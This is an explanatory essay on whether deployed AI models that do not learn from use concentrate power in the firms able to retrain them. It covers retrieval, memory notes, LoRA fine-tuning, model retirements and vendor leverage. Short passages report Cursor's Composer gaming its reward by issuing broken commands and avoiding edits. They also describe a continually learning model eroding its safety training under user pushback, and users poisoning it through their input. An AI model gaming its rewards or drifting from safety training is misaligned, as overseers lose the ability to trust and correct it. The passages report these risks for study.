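# Centralized retraining as a source of vendor leverage over deployed AI

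## How deployed AI models change when they do not learn

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to text. To train it, the developer starts with random weights, runs vast amounts of text through the model, and adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers. After training ends and people start using the model, the weights of nearly every model on the market stay the same, however many conversations it has. Such a static model changes only when someone retrains it, which can mean anything from making a small adjustment to building a new model.

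Few firms can retrain a frontier model, and many businesses build on what those firms sell. This raises the question of vendor leverage, or whether a vendor can get terms or conduct from its customers because it controls something they cannot cheaply replace. The answer depends partly on engineering. A deployed AI product has many components besides the model's weights, some of them in the customer's hands, and most of what people take for learning happens in those components. S&P Global (2026) reports that most generative AI applications do not update their weights during use, despite a common belief that they learn on the job.

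### Why a correction disappears

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life cycle as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, and deploy. Vendors collect feedback and release better versions in separate rounds, so whatever a vendor learns from this month's conversations goes into a later version.

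Still, a chatbot can use a correction made earlier in a conversation, because the model takes in the whole conversation each time it writes a reply. The amount of text a model can take in at once is its context window, and a new conversation normally starts without the text of earlier ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes writing essays with a model this way. Its first suggestions are bad, but they improve after he rewrites a paragraph and shows it the result. What the model picked up about his style is lost when the session ends.

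### The layers around the weights

Suppose a retailer runs a support assistant on a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's computers. The retailer introduces a new rule that shoppers may return sale items within 14 days of delivery. The assistant is given the rule but counts from the day of purchase, so it turns away shoppers who still have time. When one shopper objects and quotes the rule, the assistant gives the right answer, but it makes the same mistake with the next shopper.

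Seven parts of the system could change in response.

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the model | The vendor; others only if the vendor offers retraining as a service or publishes the weights | Until the next retraining |
| Vendor instructions | Text the vendor puts ahead of a conversation | The vendor | Until the vendor edits it |
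| Filters | Separate programs that check requests and replies | The vendor; the customer for any it adds | Until their owner alters them |
| Routing | Rules that pick which model answers | The vendor; the customer within its own software | Until their owner alters them |
| Customer prompt | Standing instructions that the customer's software sends with every conversation | The customer | Until the customer edits it |
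| Retrieved documents | Passages that software looks up and adds to the input | Whoever keeps the documents, usually the customer | Until someone edits or removes them |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier conversations | The software that writes them, and often the user | Until someone deletes them, and only where the software loads them |

The retailer would probably start with the documents. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of texts and pastes the relevant passages into the model's input. If the policy page is vague about when the 14 days begin, the retailer can rewrite the page, and every later conversation will use the new wording. It could also add an instruction to its prompt to count from the delivery date. *Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026) quotes the coding company Cursor on its own experiments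 with autonomous agents, where the prompts mattered more than the models or the software around them.

Stored memory helps less than it might seem to. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading chat information from a separate database, much as it would read an attached file. If a shopper complains and the system saves a note that the refund period runs from delivery, the note helps other shoppers only if the software loads it for everyone, not just for the account of the shopper who complained.

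Filters and routing mostly serve the vendor's purposes. Last Week in AI (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passes cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Those rules don't affect refund questions, but the retailer can build its own. It can hold back any reply that quotes a refund deadline until a person has read it, or send refund questions to a stronger model. A vendor can use filters, routing and its own instructions to the model to change what a customer receives without changing any weights. Vendor instructions would be an unusual place for one shop's returns policy, though, and the most the vendor could usefully add there is general advice to check which date a deadline runs from.

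The remaining option is to change the model's weights. Some vendors let customers fine-tune a model, which means retraining it on a smaller set of examples to fit it to a task. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give customers more freedom to change them. But changing the weights is a clumsy way to fix a refund rule, because the rule will change again and is hard to remove once it is in the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative draws the same contrast for harmful content, saying that an operator can delete a bad document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad pattern from a model's weights.

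The retailer can therefore fix its problem the same day without asking the vendor, but the fix covers only one rule. The model is no better at reading deadlines than before, and it may make the same kind of mistake with next month's warranty terms. Correcting the underlying tendency requires new weights or a different model.

### What counts as continual learning

Continual learning means that a model improves from its own use and keeps the improvement, without a separate retraining project. If the support assistant could learn this way, the shopper's objection would change its weights, and the next shopper would get the right date without anyone at the retailer editing anything.

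Some papers use "continual learning" to cover more than changes to a model's weights. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, by Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, defines it as the ability to acquire, retain and refine knowledge over time, without specifying where that knowledge is stored. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), led from UC Berkeley, defines it as growing competence in a changing world, and counts edits to prompts as well as to weights. The Oxford piece reserves the term for changes to the weights and expressly excludes recalled chats and retrieved files. This narrow sense is the useful one for analyzing vendor leverage, because a customer can read and edit its own prompts and files but usually not a vendor's weights.

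A long context window does not give a model lasting learning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in roughly 2 million tokens (word fragments), about 25 novels by Transformer's count, but the next session still started without them. Memory files carry over between sessions, but only as notes for the model to read. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that they work just like the summaries a model writes when its context window fills up, since both are compressed text left for a later instance to read. The essay predicts that such notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, as newer models write and use them better.

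Patel doubts that notes can fully substitute for learning. He compares them to a saxophone class in which each student makes one attempt, leaves, and hands written advice to a successor who has never held the instrument. No student would ever play well, however good the advice became. He sees a small version of this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which will undo an optimization he worked out with it earlier because its summary left out the reason. The objection is a good one for skills and tacit judgment, but it has little force for a refund rule, which can be written in one sentence.

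### Why vendors still ship fixed versions

A neural network stores many facts and skills in the same weights, so training it on something new can badly damage what it learned before. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a recent paper, tested eight updating methods on one small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, which went through three unrelated tasks in a row: using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology. To measure forgetting, the researchers take the accuracy on each earlier task at the end of the sequence, subtract the accuracy just after training on that task, and average the differences. A negative number means the model forgot. A method that only rewrites the prompt raised the finance score by almost 40% and then lost nearly all of the gain during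 the biology stage, so forgetting can happen even when the weights do not change. Only one method, self-distillation, finished with all three scores at or above where they started. It trains the model on new examples while pulling its answers toward those of its previous version.

A second experiment in the paper is close to the refund case. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, picked out facts that had changed, and tried to teach the model those while leaving a control set of unchanged facts alone. Self-distillation did badly, with the score on the unchanged facts falling from about 0.30 to about 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, handled changed facts better but lost accuracy on a third task where the rewards were noisy. These results are for one small model, and a larger one might behave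 differently, but they suggest that a vendor cannot yet rely on one updating method for every kind of update.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He recently co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning, so he has a stake in being right.

Even a model that forgot nothing would need to learn from very little feedback. In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that current models are worse than people at two things, sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each example or piece of feedback, and reliably judging whether their own work went well. A new employee needs to hear about the delivery date only once, but Cursor needs far more feedback to retrain its coding model Composer on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani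 and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle uses billions of tokens of user interactions, and that the signal is noisy enough to require large batches. One shopper's complaint would have no noticeable effect in a loop like that.

A vendor, customer or government institute that tests a static model can assume that people will use the model it tested. A model that learns from use gradually stops matching its test results, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how that could happen without an attacker. Users push back on refusals, most of them turn out to have honest reasons, and a model that updates on user satisfaction gradually refuses less. Its safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, with nothing to protect it from these updates. Aubakirova and Bornstein, who work at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz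 and want continual learning to succeed, add that people could slowly poison the model through what they type, and that private information from their conversations could end up in weights that serve others.

Cursor has already encountered a mild form of this. Its training process used to discard any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since those examples never counted against it. Later, it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on the code it edited. Jackson and colleagues caught the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and corrected both by changing the reward. It helped that they had a fixed version of the model to inspect at each step.

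### Where continual learning stands in late 2026

As far as public evidence shows, the general-purpose models sold by the large laboratories still do not learn from use. Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Patel still described continual learning as a future development in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026). A month later, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, told Patel in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that failure to solve continual learning was one of the likelier technical reasons the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036.

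AI laboratories have sounded more confident. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence continual learning is easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* similarly argues that existing techniques may scale and bring the change sooner than most people expect. Little of this work has reached products yet.

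Continual learning is further along in narrow systems. MVTec, a maker of industrial vision software, has released a continual-learning feature for production lines whose conditions change, according to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026). Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations, where a model has to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones. Cost-related indicators were more than 40% lower than with the alternatives, including ordinary fine-tuning. Forgetting and testing are much easier to manage in these models than in a chatbot because each model does one job with a measurable outcome.

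Some vendors retrain deployed models on usage data so often that outsiders easily mistake the practice for continual learning. *InitGen* (2026) describes a component of a digital assistant that suggests ways to start an interaction. Its operators update it daily on a recent window of user behavior, and the daily updates alone raised the click-through rate by a further 20.1%. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version of Tab, its code-completion model, and collect the data for the next training step. In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, the company described a similar loop for Composer that can ship an improved version every five hours. In a live comparison, users of the retrained Composer 1.5 sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the code.

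Five hours is fast, but this is still retraining. Each version is static while it serves users. Cursor tests each version before release and decides which user reactions count as success. It built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, so it did not need a frontier model of its own.

Research systems go further, on a smaller scale. Google's Nested Learning gives a model fast weights that update immediately and slow ones that hold steady. Transformer reports that the demonstration model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Gemini 3 Pro, and that Nested Learning's lead author told an investor he doubted the method was enough by itself. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the startup Engram proposes to train a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model knows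 the company as a long-serving employee would.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a loop that resembles Cursor's. The model works in the user's environment, software extracts lessons from the record of that work, training adds those lessons to the weights, and the improved model returns to the user's environment to repeat the process. All training happens on the server, and the paper presents it as a practical advantage that the user's side only has to supply the interactions.

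## The argument from static models to concentrated power

If a model's weights change only through retraining, everyone who uses the model depends on whoever can retrain it. Some writers go further and argue from five premises that the absence of continual learning concentrates power in the few firms that train frontier models.

1. Deployed models do not learn from use.
2. Lasting adaptation therefore requires retraining.
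3. Few firms can do the retraining that matters.
4. Customers need the results and cannot cheaply go elsewhere.
5. One update reaches all of a vendor's customers.

If all five are true, those firms have power over everyone who builds on their models, and would have less if deployed models could learn.

### Who has argued what

Bell and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument in the scholarly literature. They write that today's models are static, that keeping them current takes "centralised retraining", and that only a few industry giants can do this at scale, which creates a risk of monopoly. They propose continual learning as the remedy, preferably with many specialized models that keep evolving and that software combines as needed. But their argument about monopoly rests much more on the cost of training (premise 3) than on whether customers can leave. On premise 5, they warn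 that a centralized model can be a single point of failure.

Yichuan Zhang, chief executive of the AI company Boltzbit, puts more emphasis on customers' dependence. His article *The democratization of AI stopped at the wrong layer* argues that the industry has made models easy to use but almost impossible to make. He says laboratories have to retrain every six to 12 months to stay current, and the scarcity of training capability protects their market position. In a second article, for European Business Magazine, Zhang adds that if a vendor changed its terms, a company could lose overnight everything it has built on that vendor's model. He thinks the dependency would end if customers could train their own models continuously. Boltzbit sells systems for doing that, so he has a commercial interest in both the problem he describes and the solution he proposes.

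The computer scientist Andy Konwinski reaches a similar conclusion without the first two premises. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he points to the billions of dollars it takes to train a new frontier model, the scarcity of computing power, and the movement of talent into a few closed laboratories. He does not mention continual learning. If cost alone explains the concentration, static weights may add nothing to it.

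Patel accepts premise 1 but reaches the opposite conclusion. He denies premise 4, at least for now, because he can start a software project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. He thinks lock-in will come with continual learning, when changing vendors will mean giving up a model that has been learning the customer's business for months.

### Two meanings of retraining

Premise 1 holds for the general-purpose models large laboratories sell. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting. According to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a deployed system may collect logs and documents and still be no better on day 500 than on day one.

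Premises 2 and 3 are harder to reconcile because they use "retraining" to mean different things. Transformer describes an update as training the model again on all the old material together with the new, which is a fair description of building a new model from scratch. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that a developer can also adjust existing weights without repeating the original training. Customers can do something similar by fine-tuning, which, according to Bell and colleagues, needs only task-specific data and can run on modest hardware.

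Training a new model costs far more than fine-tuning an existing one. Bell and colleagues cite estimates of tens of millions of dollars for a model on the scale of GPT-4.5, while Konwinski puts the all-in cost of a new frontier version in the billions. Part of that gap probably reflects what each figure includes, since an all-in cost would cover staff and failed experiments as well as the final training run. Either sum is far more than the retailer with the refund problem could pay, but it may well be able to afford a fine-tune.

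If retraining means any change to the weights, premise 3 is false. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and found a growing layer of organizations that fine-tune, compress or repackage models built by others. If retraining means building a new frontier model, premise 3 is true but premise 2 is false, because plenty of lasting adaptation doesn't require a new model, including something as simple as rewriting a policy page, which lasts until someone edits it.

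The argument can be repaired by limiting it to improvements that come mostly from frontier training, such as better reasoning or the ability to finish longer programming jobs. A customer cannot get these by fine-tuning an old model or adding documents to it. This narrower argument depends more on Premise 4. A shop that wants correct refund dates does not need those improvements, but a software company whose competitors have the newest coding model may need them badly.

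### What leverage is

A vendor has leverage when it can get a customer to accept terms or do things the customer would otherwise refuse. It can get concessions worth at most what the customer would lose by leaving.

Suppose the retailer's assistant is worth $500,000 a year to it after paying the vendor. The best alternative would be worth $450,000, and moving to it would cost $80,000 once. If the retailer is planning only a year ahead, leaving would cost it $130,000, so it will put up with a price rise, or an unwelcome condition, of up to that amount. More generally,

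L = T × (V − A) + S

where L is the limit of the vendor's leverage, T is the number of years the customer plans for, V and A are the yearly values of the current model and the best alternative, and S is the switching cost. Over five years, the limit in this example is $330,000, or $66,000 a year. The switching cost matters less the longer the customer plans to stay, while a gap in quality counts every year.

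The formula also shows why premise 3 is not enough by itself. If four firms can train frontier models and the models are about equally good, V − A is close to zero and each vendor's leverage is little more than the switching cost. The firms would have much more leverage if each were far ahead at something its customers needed, or if they all imposed the same terms.

### Four powers

Leverage can come from several different powers, and a vendor may have some of them without the others.

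A vendor that can alter a model can change how it behaves while a customer is relying on it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), a conceptual paper about armed forces that buy commercial models, calls one form of this "version drift". The vendor updates the model or its safety filters, and the customer finds that the pattern of errors and refusals has changed. The change can also be deliberate and hidden. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reports that Anthropic reversed a policy of discreetly hampering researchers who used Claude Fable 5 to create competing models.

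A vendor withholds an improvement when it keeps a better version from a customer, either temporarily or permanently. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. A delay like that becomes leverage if the vendor offers earlier access in exchange for something, but a vendor may also delay a release just to allow more time for testing.

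A vendor can end a customer's use of a model by withdrawing it. Zhang writes that OpenAI has given organizations three to six months to move their work off retired versions. The threat alone may be enough to give the vendor leverage because, as Wei and Shu point out, the possibility of withdrawal changes the bargaining once an institution has built its work around one family of models.

The power to set the price is the most ordinary of the four, and competition limits it most directly. Javaid Sofi observes in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, that model providers lose pricing power as their models become more interchangeable.

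Only the power to withhold improvements follows directly from premises 1 and 2. If a model cannot improve in use, it improves only when someone retrains it, and they can refuse. A vendor has the other three powers over almost any software it runs on its own computers. The owner of a payroll service, for example, can change it, close it or raise its price, even though the service does not learn from its users.

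### Market share and political power

A vendor's leverage depends on how difficult or expensive it would be for its customers to leave, which market share doesn't measure. Longpre and colleagues measure concentration partly with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. A market split equally among four firms scores 0.25, and a monopoly scores 1. The score would be the same whether customers needed an afternoon or two years to leave.

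Their own figures illustrate the difference. Among models released between August 2024 and August 2025, the largest share of downloads, 16.4%, went to lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models to run on personal computers. DeepSeek, which trains its own models, had 9.6%. Yet lmstudio-community has very little leverage, because anyone can get the same models elsewhere and the copies people have already downloaded keep working.

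A vendor that makes a hospital pay more has commercial leverage. Its power is political, and closer to a government's, when it decides what a public authority may do or who may carry out AI research. Konwinski worries that commercial leverage leads to political power, because a firm that controls access to frontier AI can come to see itself as the technology's governor. Wei and Shu describe an intermediate case, in which a supplier limits what an army can do despite having no formal authority to command it.

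Commercial leverage amounts to political power only if public bodies depend on the model and cannot overrule its vendor. Governments have powers that ordinary customers lack. In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, although a court later found the government's measures against the company unlawful. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, writes in *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable* (2026) that the political economy will not tolerate a future in which a few models take all the value.

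### When static weights would count as a driver

The claim that static weights drive the concentration of power implies that power would be less concentrated if models kept learning after deployment and all else stayed the same. Testing this requires holding constant the cost of training, whether vendors publish their weights, and who runs the models, because each of these could also explain the concentration.

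Training cost is the most obvious rival explanation for concentrated power. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) traces concentration to computing power, cloud infrastructure, specialized chips, data, talent and routes to market. It proposes splitting training into pieces that consumer hardware can handle, which would help even if every resulting model were static. If a new frontier model cost as little as a fine-tune, a customer who disliked one vendor's model could have another one made.

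Closed weights are a second possible source of vendor control. Dries Buytaert, who created the web-publishing software Drupal, writes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that the provider of a hosted, closed model typically keeps the weights, controls access and decides when to update the service. When a developer publishes the weights, different organizations can take over those roles. An open-weight model is just as static as a closed one, so a model's inability to learn after deployment cannot explain the difference in control.

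People disagree more about hosting. At Davos in January 2026, Nadella said that a company is sovereign if it can put its own knowledge into its models' weights, and that the location of the data center matters least (heise, *Microsoft CEO Nadella*). Sofi replies that a company that follows this advice and makes its models swappable becomes more dependent on its cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 63% of the cloud market between them, and Microsoft earns money there whichever model a customer picks. Sofi's argument is stronger, because a company can own its weights outright and still face a cloud provider that raises prices or is very expensive to leave.

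### Four cases

Either the vendor or the customer can run the weights, and in either case the weights can be static or learn, which gives four combinations. In this table, "the customer" includes one that rents computers from a cloud company unconnected with the model's vendor.

| Case | Alter the model | Withhold an improvement | Withdraw the model | Set the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor runs it; it does not learn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the limits of competition |
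| Vendor runs it; it learns | Yes, and the vendor can also decide what it learns from | Yes, and the vendor can also stop the learning | Yes, and the customer may lose what the model learned | Yes, with more room if what it learned cannot move |
| Customer runs it; it does not learn | No | Yes, and the customer's copy ages | Not in practice, though a license may expire | Only for the license and later versions |
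| Customer runs it; it learns | No, unless the customer installs the vendor's updates | Only improvements the copy cannot learn for itself | Not in practice, though a license may expire | Only for the license, later versions and any learning software |

Most business customers are in the first row, where the vendor has all four powers. If the model started to learn and nothing else changed, they would move to the second row, and the vendor would still have all four. Customers would no longer have to wait for a new version every time the model improved, but the vendor would hold whatever the model had learned. Nadella proposes that a company is in control if it can replace a general-purpose model without losing the expertise built up around it. A customer in the second row would fail that test unless its contract let it take the learned weights in a form another vendor could use.

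Vendors can already learn from customers in the first row, though more slowly, by using their conversations in the next round of training where the contract allows it. In a July 2026 essay quoted in PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how*, Nadella argues that value will collect with whoever owns the learning infrastructure if learning flows in only one direction. He does not measure how much value moves this way.

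The arrangement in the third row protects the customer because a vendor cannot rewrite a file on someone else's computer. This is true even of some closed models. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is deployed in a national security system. The company's limits on military use are purely contractual, and it cannot enforce them technically.

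But the copy becomes outdated as the world changes. Bell and colleagues describe a model with fixed weights as a snapshot of the world at the time of training. Its accuracy can fall even if the weights and the task stay the same. After three years, a retailer's copy would lack information about new products, payment methods and kinds of fraud. The retailer could supply many of the missing facts through retrieved documents, and it could fine-tune the copy, but the weights would be fixed again once fine-tuning ended. Its competitors might also have moved to more capable models, and retrieved documents would not close that gap. The retailer would eventually want a newer model, and if only one vendor had a suitable one, that vendor could set the terms.

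In the fourth row, the copy would learn about new products and new frauds from its own work, so the retailer would have less reason to return to the vendor. Zhang adds the condition that the customer must own both the learning system and the computers it runs on. Even then, a model that learned only from one shop's conversations would be unlikely to match the general abilities of the next frontier model. Learning would reduce this retailer's dependence on the vendor without ending it, whereas a retailer using a hosted model could become more dependent than before.

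## What customers can change without the vendor

Premise 2 already fails for simple fixes such as the retailer's policy page. Beyond those, a customer's independence from the vendor depends on how much it can change with prompts, documents and notes, whether it can change the weights itself when those are not enough, and how much of its work remains usable when the vendor retires the underlying model.

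### Prompts and retrieved documents

A prompt is the easiest thing to change. It can hold anything that fits in a page of instructions, such as rules, the tone of a reply or a few worked examples. But the customer pays for the text every time the model reads it. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens for its newest model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At that price, a 2,000-token prompt costs $4,000 over a million conversations, before any discount for repeated text.

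Customers can keep their prompts when a vendor retires a model, though they have to test them again on the next one. They are also less dependent on the vendor if they store the prompts themselves. OpenAI used to store reusable prompts for its customers, but in June 2026 it announced that the feature would end on November 30 and told customers to move the text into their own software.

Retrieval can cover far more material because the model reads only the passages the search returns, but it cannot make the model apply them well. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) used a test in which a model serves simulated bank customers and has to find the bank's rules among roughly 700 policy documents. With document search alone, the open-weight model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 5 in 24.8%. Even when the test's designers put the relevant documents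 in the prompt, the best models they tried reached only about 40%.

When a vendor retires a model, a customer keeps its documents but may have to rebuild its search index. Many retrieval systems search by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from each passage. When OpenAI retired its first embedding models in January 2024, customers had to compute new embeddings for their documents with a newer model, and OpenAI promised to cover the cost.

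### Notes from experience

Stored memory extends retrieval by having the system write its own documents. After each job, the model records what worked or failed, and software looks up those notes when a similar job comes along.

Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes memory software of this kind, tested it on the same banking tasks. Each model attempted 97 tasks four times, starting with no notes. After each conversation, it wrote a rule saying what to do in a given situation. In one version, the model saw only whether it had succeeded, while in another it also saw the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Each model then tried the tasks with the other model's notes. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

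| Model | Document search only | Own notes, told only right or wrong | Own notes, shown the correct actions after failing | The other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

The last column matters most for vendor leverage because it shows that notes written by one company's model helped another company's model. Mistral Large even did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own. A customer that keeps its notes in its own files can take them along when it changes vendor. However, the experiment measures only how well notes help when a familiar situation comes back. Each condition ran once, and the feedback was always correct, whereas a shopper's complaint may be wrong.

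Notes can also get worse with use. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes agents that keep rewriting their notes as they gain experience. In the clearest case, an agent became worse at the problems its notes came from. Each rewrite builds on the previous one, so small errors accumulate. In a test on abstract puzzles with GPT-5.4, forbidding the model to overwrite old notes raised accuracy by 6.8 points. Also hiding the old notes while it wrote new ones increased the total gain to 26.8 points. A customer can make both changes without the vendor's help.

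A customer can also store some lessons as programs. *Metis* (2026) found that text notes take far fewer resources to create and carry over better to unfamiliar tasks, while code runs more efficiently but breaks more easily when the task changes. For the retailer's refund deadline, a short program that counts 14 days from delivery would probably be safer than any note.

### Can notes carry a skill?

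Patel thinks there is a limit to what customers can achieve without the vendor. He concludes from his saxophone comparison that an AI that can only write itself text files between sessions will not do whole jobs as competently as a person.

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) makes a more technical version of the argument. A model's output depends on its weights and the text it is given, and notes change only the text. A model can follow a good note, but it loses that ability if the note is removed. When a task needs a combination that the notes don't cover, the model has to rely on its unchanged weights.

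*Memento-Skills* (2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same division. If behavior depends on both the weights and the text, improving the text improves behavior, and a system can keep collecting written skills after deployment without retraining. The banking results support this, since both models improved considerably with their weights frozen.

But those results also give Patel some support. Claude Sonnet 5 saw the correct actions after every failure, yet it still failed 49 of the 97 tasks on its fourth attempt. Some of those failures may have happened because the model didn't find the right note, or because the simulated customer behaved differently between attempts. Still, having the answer in writing was often not enough. None of these experiments tests Patel's case, a skill that is hard to put into words and takes long practice, so his claim remains plausible but unproven.

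### How low-rank fine-tuning works

Customers who want to change the weights rarely need to change all of them. The usual shortcut is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and learns a correction to add to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The customer picks the rank, r, which is small, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. Training adjusts only A and B, so the number of trainable weights falls from d × k to r × (d + k).

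A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 correction to it has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. A model with 8 billion weights might have 32 layers with four such matrices in each. Correcting all 128 matrices takes about 16.8 million trainable weights, or 0.2% of the model's total. At two bytes per weight, the full correction, known as an adapter, is a 34-megabyte file, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model.

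The small adapter mainly saves memory during training, while most of the saving in computation comes from using less text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Training the 8-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens of a customer's examples would therefore take about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, and somewhat fewer with LoRA. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 12 million times as many. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵.

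A rank-16 correction is small, but it can change each matrix in only 16 independent directions. That seems to be enough for many purposes. Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Route to Remember* that accuracy barely changed between ranks 16 and 128, and that retraining all the weights did no better than an adapter.

### The same facts in weights and in text

Fang and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, also ran one of the most direct comparisons of storing information in weights and in text. They extracted the important facts from eight users' long chat histories and stored them either as text or in a separate adapter for each user. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, then answered 1,438 questions, each asked right after the session that made it answerable.

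Searching the stored text gave 47.8% correct answers, and putting all the extracted facts into the prompt gave 51.9%. An adapter trained by ordinary fine-tuning on example answers scored 36.9%. The best single method was an adapter trained by self-distillation, which scored 59.9%. In this version of self-distillation, the model answers without the facts in its prompt, and training moves its answers closer to those it gives with the facts included.

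The adapter had lost its advantage when the researchers asked the same questions 80 sessions later. Its score had fallen to 32.4%, while text search still scored 40.1%. The adapter also invented salaries and body weights that the users had never mentioned, because a model cannot search its weights to check whether a fact is missing. Checking the adapter's answers against the text, and answering again from the text when they disagreed, gave the best result, 66.1%.

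An adapter takes more compute to create than supplying the same information as text, but less to use. Counting only the tokens processed, the adapter broke even with putting a user's whole history in the prompt after about 600 questions, and with text search after about 100,000. For most of what a retailer wants its assistant to know, text is cheaper and easier to correct.

Customers of hosted models can use only the training methods the vendor offers. If the vendor offers only ordinary fine-tuning on examples, they are limited to the method that did worst here. Its disadvantage shrank with larger models, though, so it may matter less for models near the frontier.

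### What happens when the vendor retires the base

Fine-tuning through a vendor's service is convenient because the vendor supplies the computers. The customer uploads examples and gets back the name of a model that only that customer can use. The customer keeps the examples, but the changed weights stay with the vendor.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that the base models ada, babbage, curie and davinci would go out of service on January 4, 2024, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of them. Customers who wanted to continue had to fine-tune a replacement on a newer base model. OpenAI acknowledged that this would be difficult and promised support and priority access to fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

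Training fees were the smaller part of the loss. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, training cost $0.40 to $30 per million tokens, depending on the model, so a fine-tune on 10 million tokens would have cost $4 to $300. But the replacement started from different weights and could make different mistakes, so customers had to repeat their testing.

When a vendor retires a base model, customers also lose the versions they fine-tuned from it. OpenAI has scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on October 23, 2026. This time customers may have no replacement within the service, because OpenAI is also ending self-serve fine-tuning. It has refused organizations new to fine-tuning since May 7, 2026, and its remaining customers can start jobs only until January 6, 2027. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down on January 14, so a customer that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on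 the last possible day would have about a week to use the result.

OpenAI does not necessarily let customers fine-tune the models it recommends as replacements. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), a reply says that the replacement column only shows where to send requests, and that the public documentation did not list any GPT-5 model as a base for fine-tuning. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer asks whether the money they spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini was wasted. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running past its shutdown date. Other customers can turn their training examples into prompts and notes, or take them to another vendor or an open-weight model.

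### Retraining an open-weight model

A customer who downloads the weights chooses the training method and keeps the result. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so the customer still has to fine-tune again to move to a newer base model, but can decide when.

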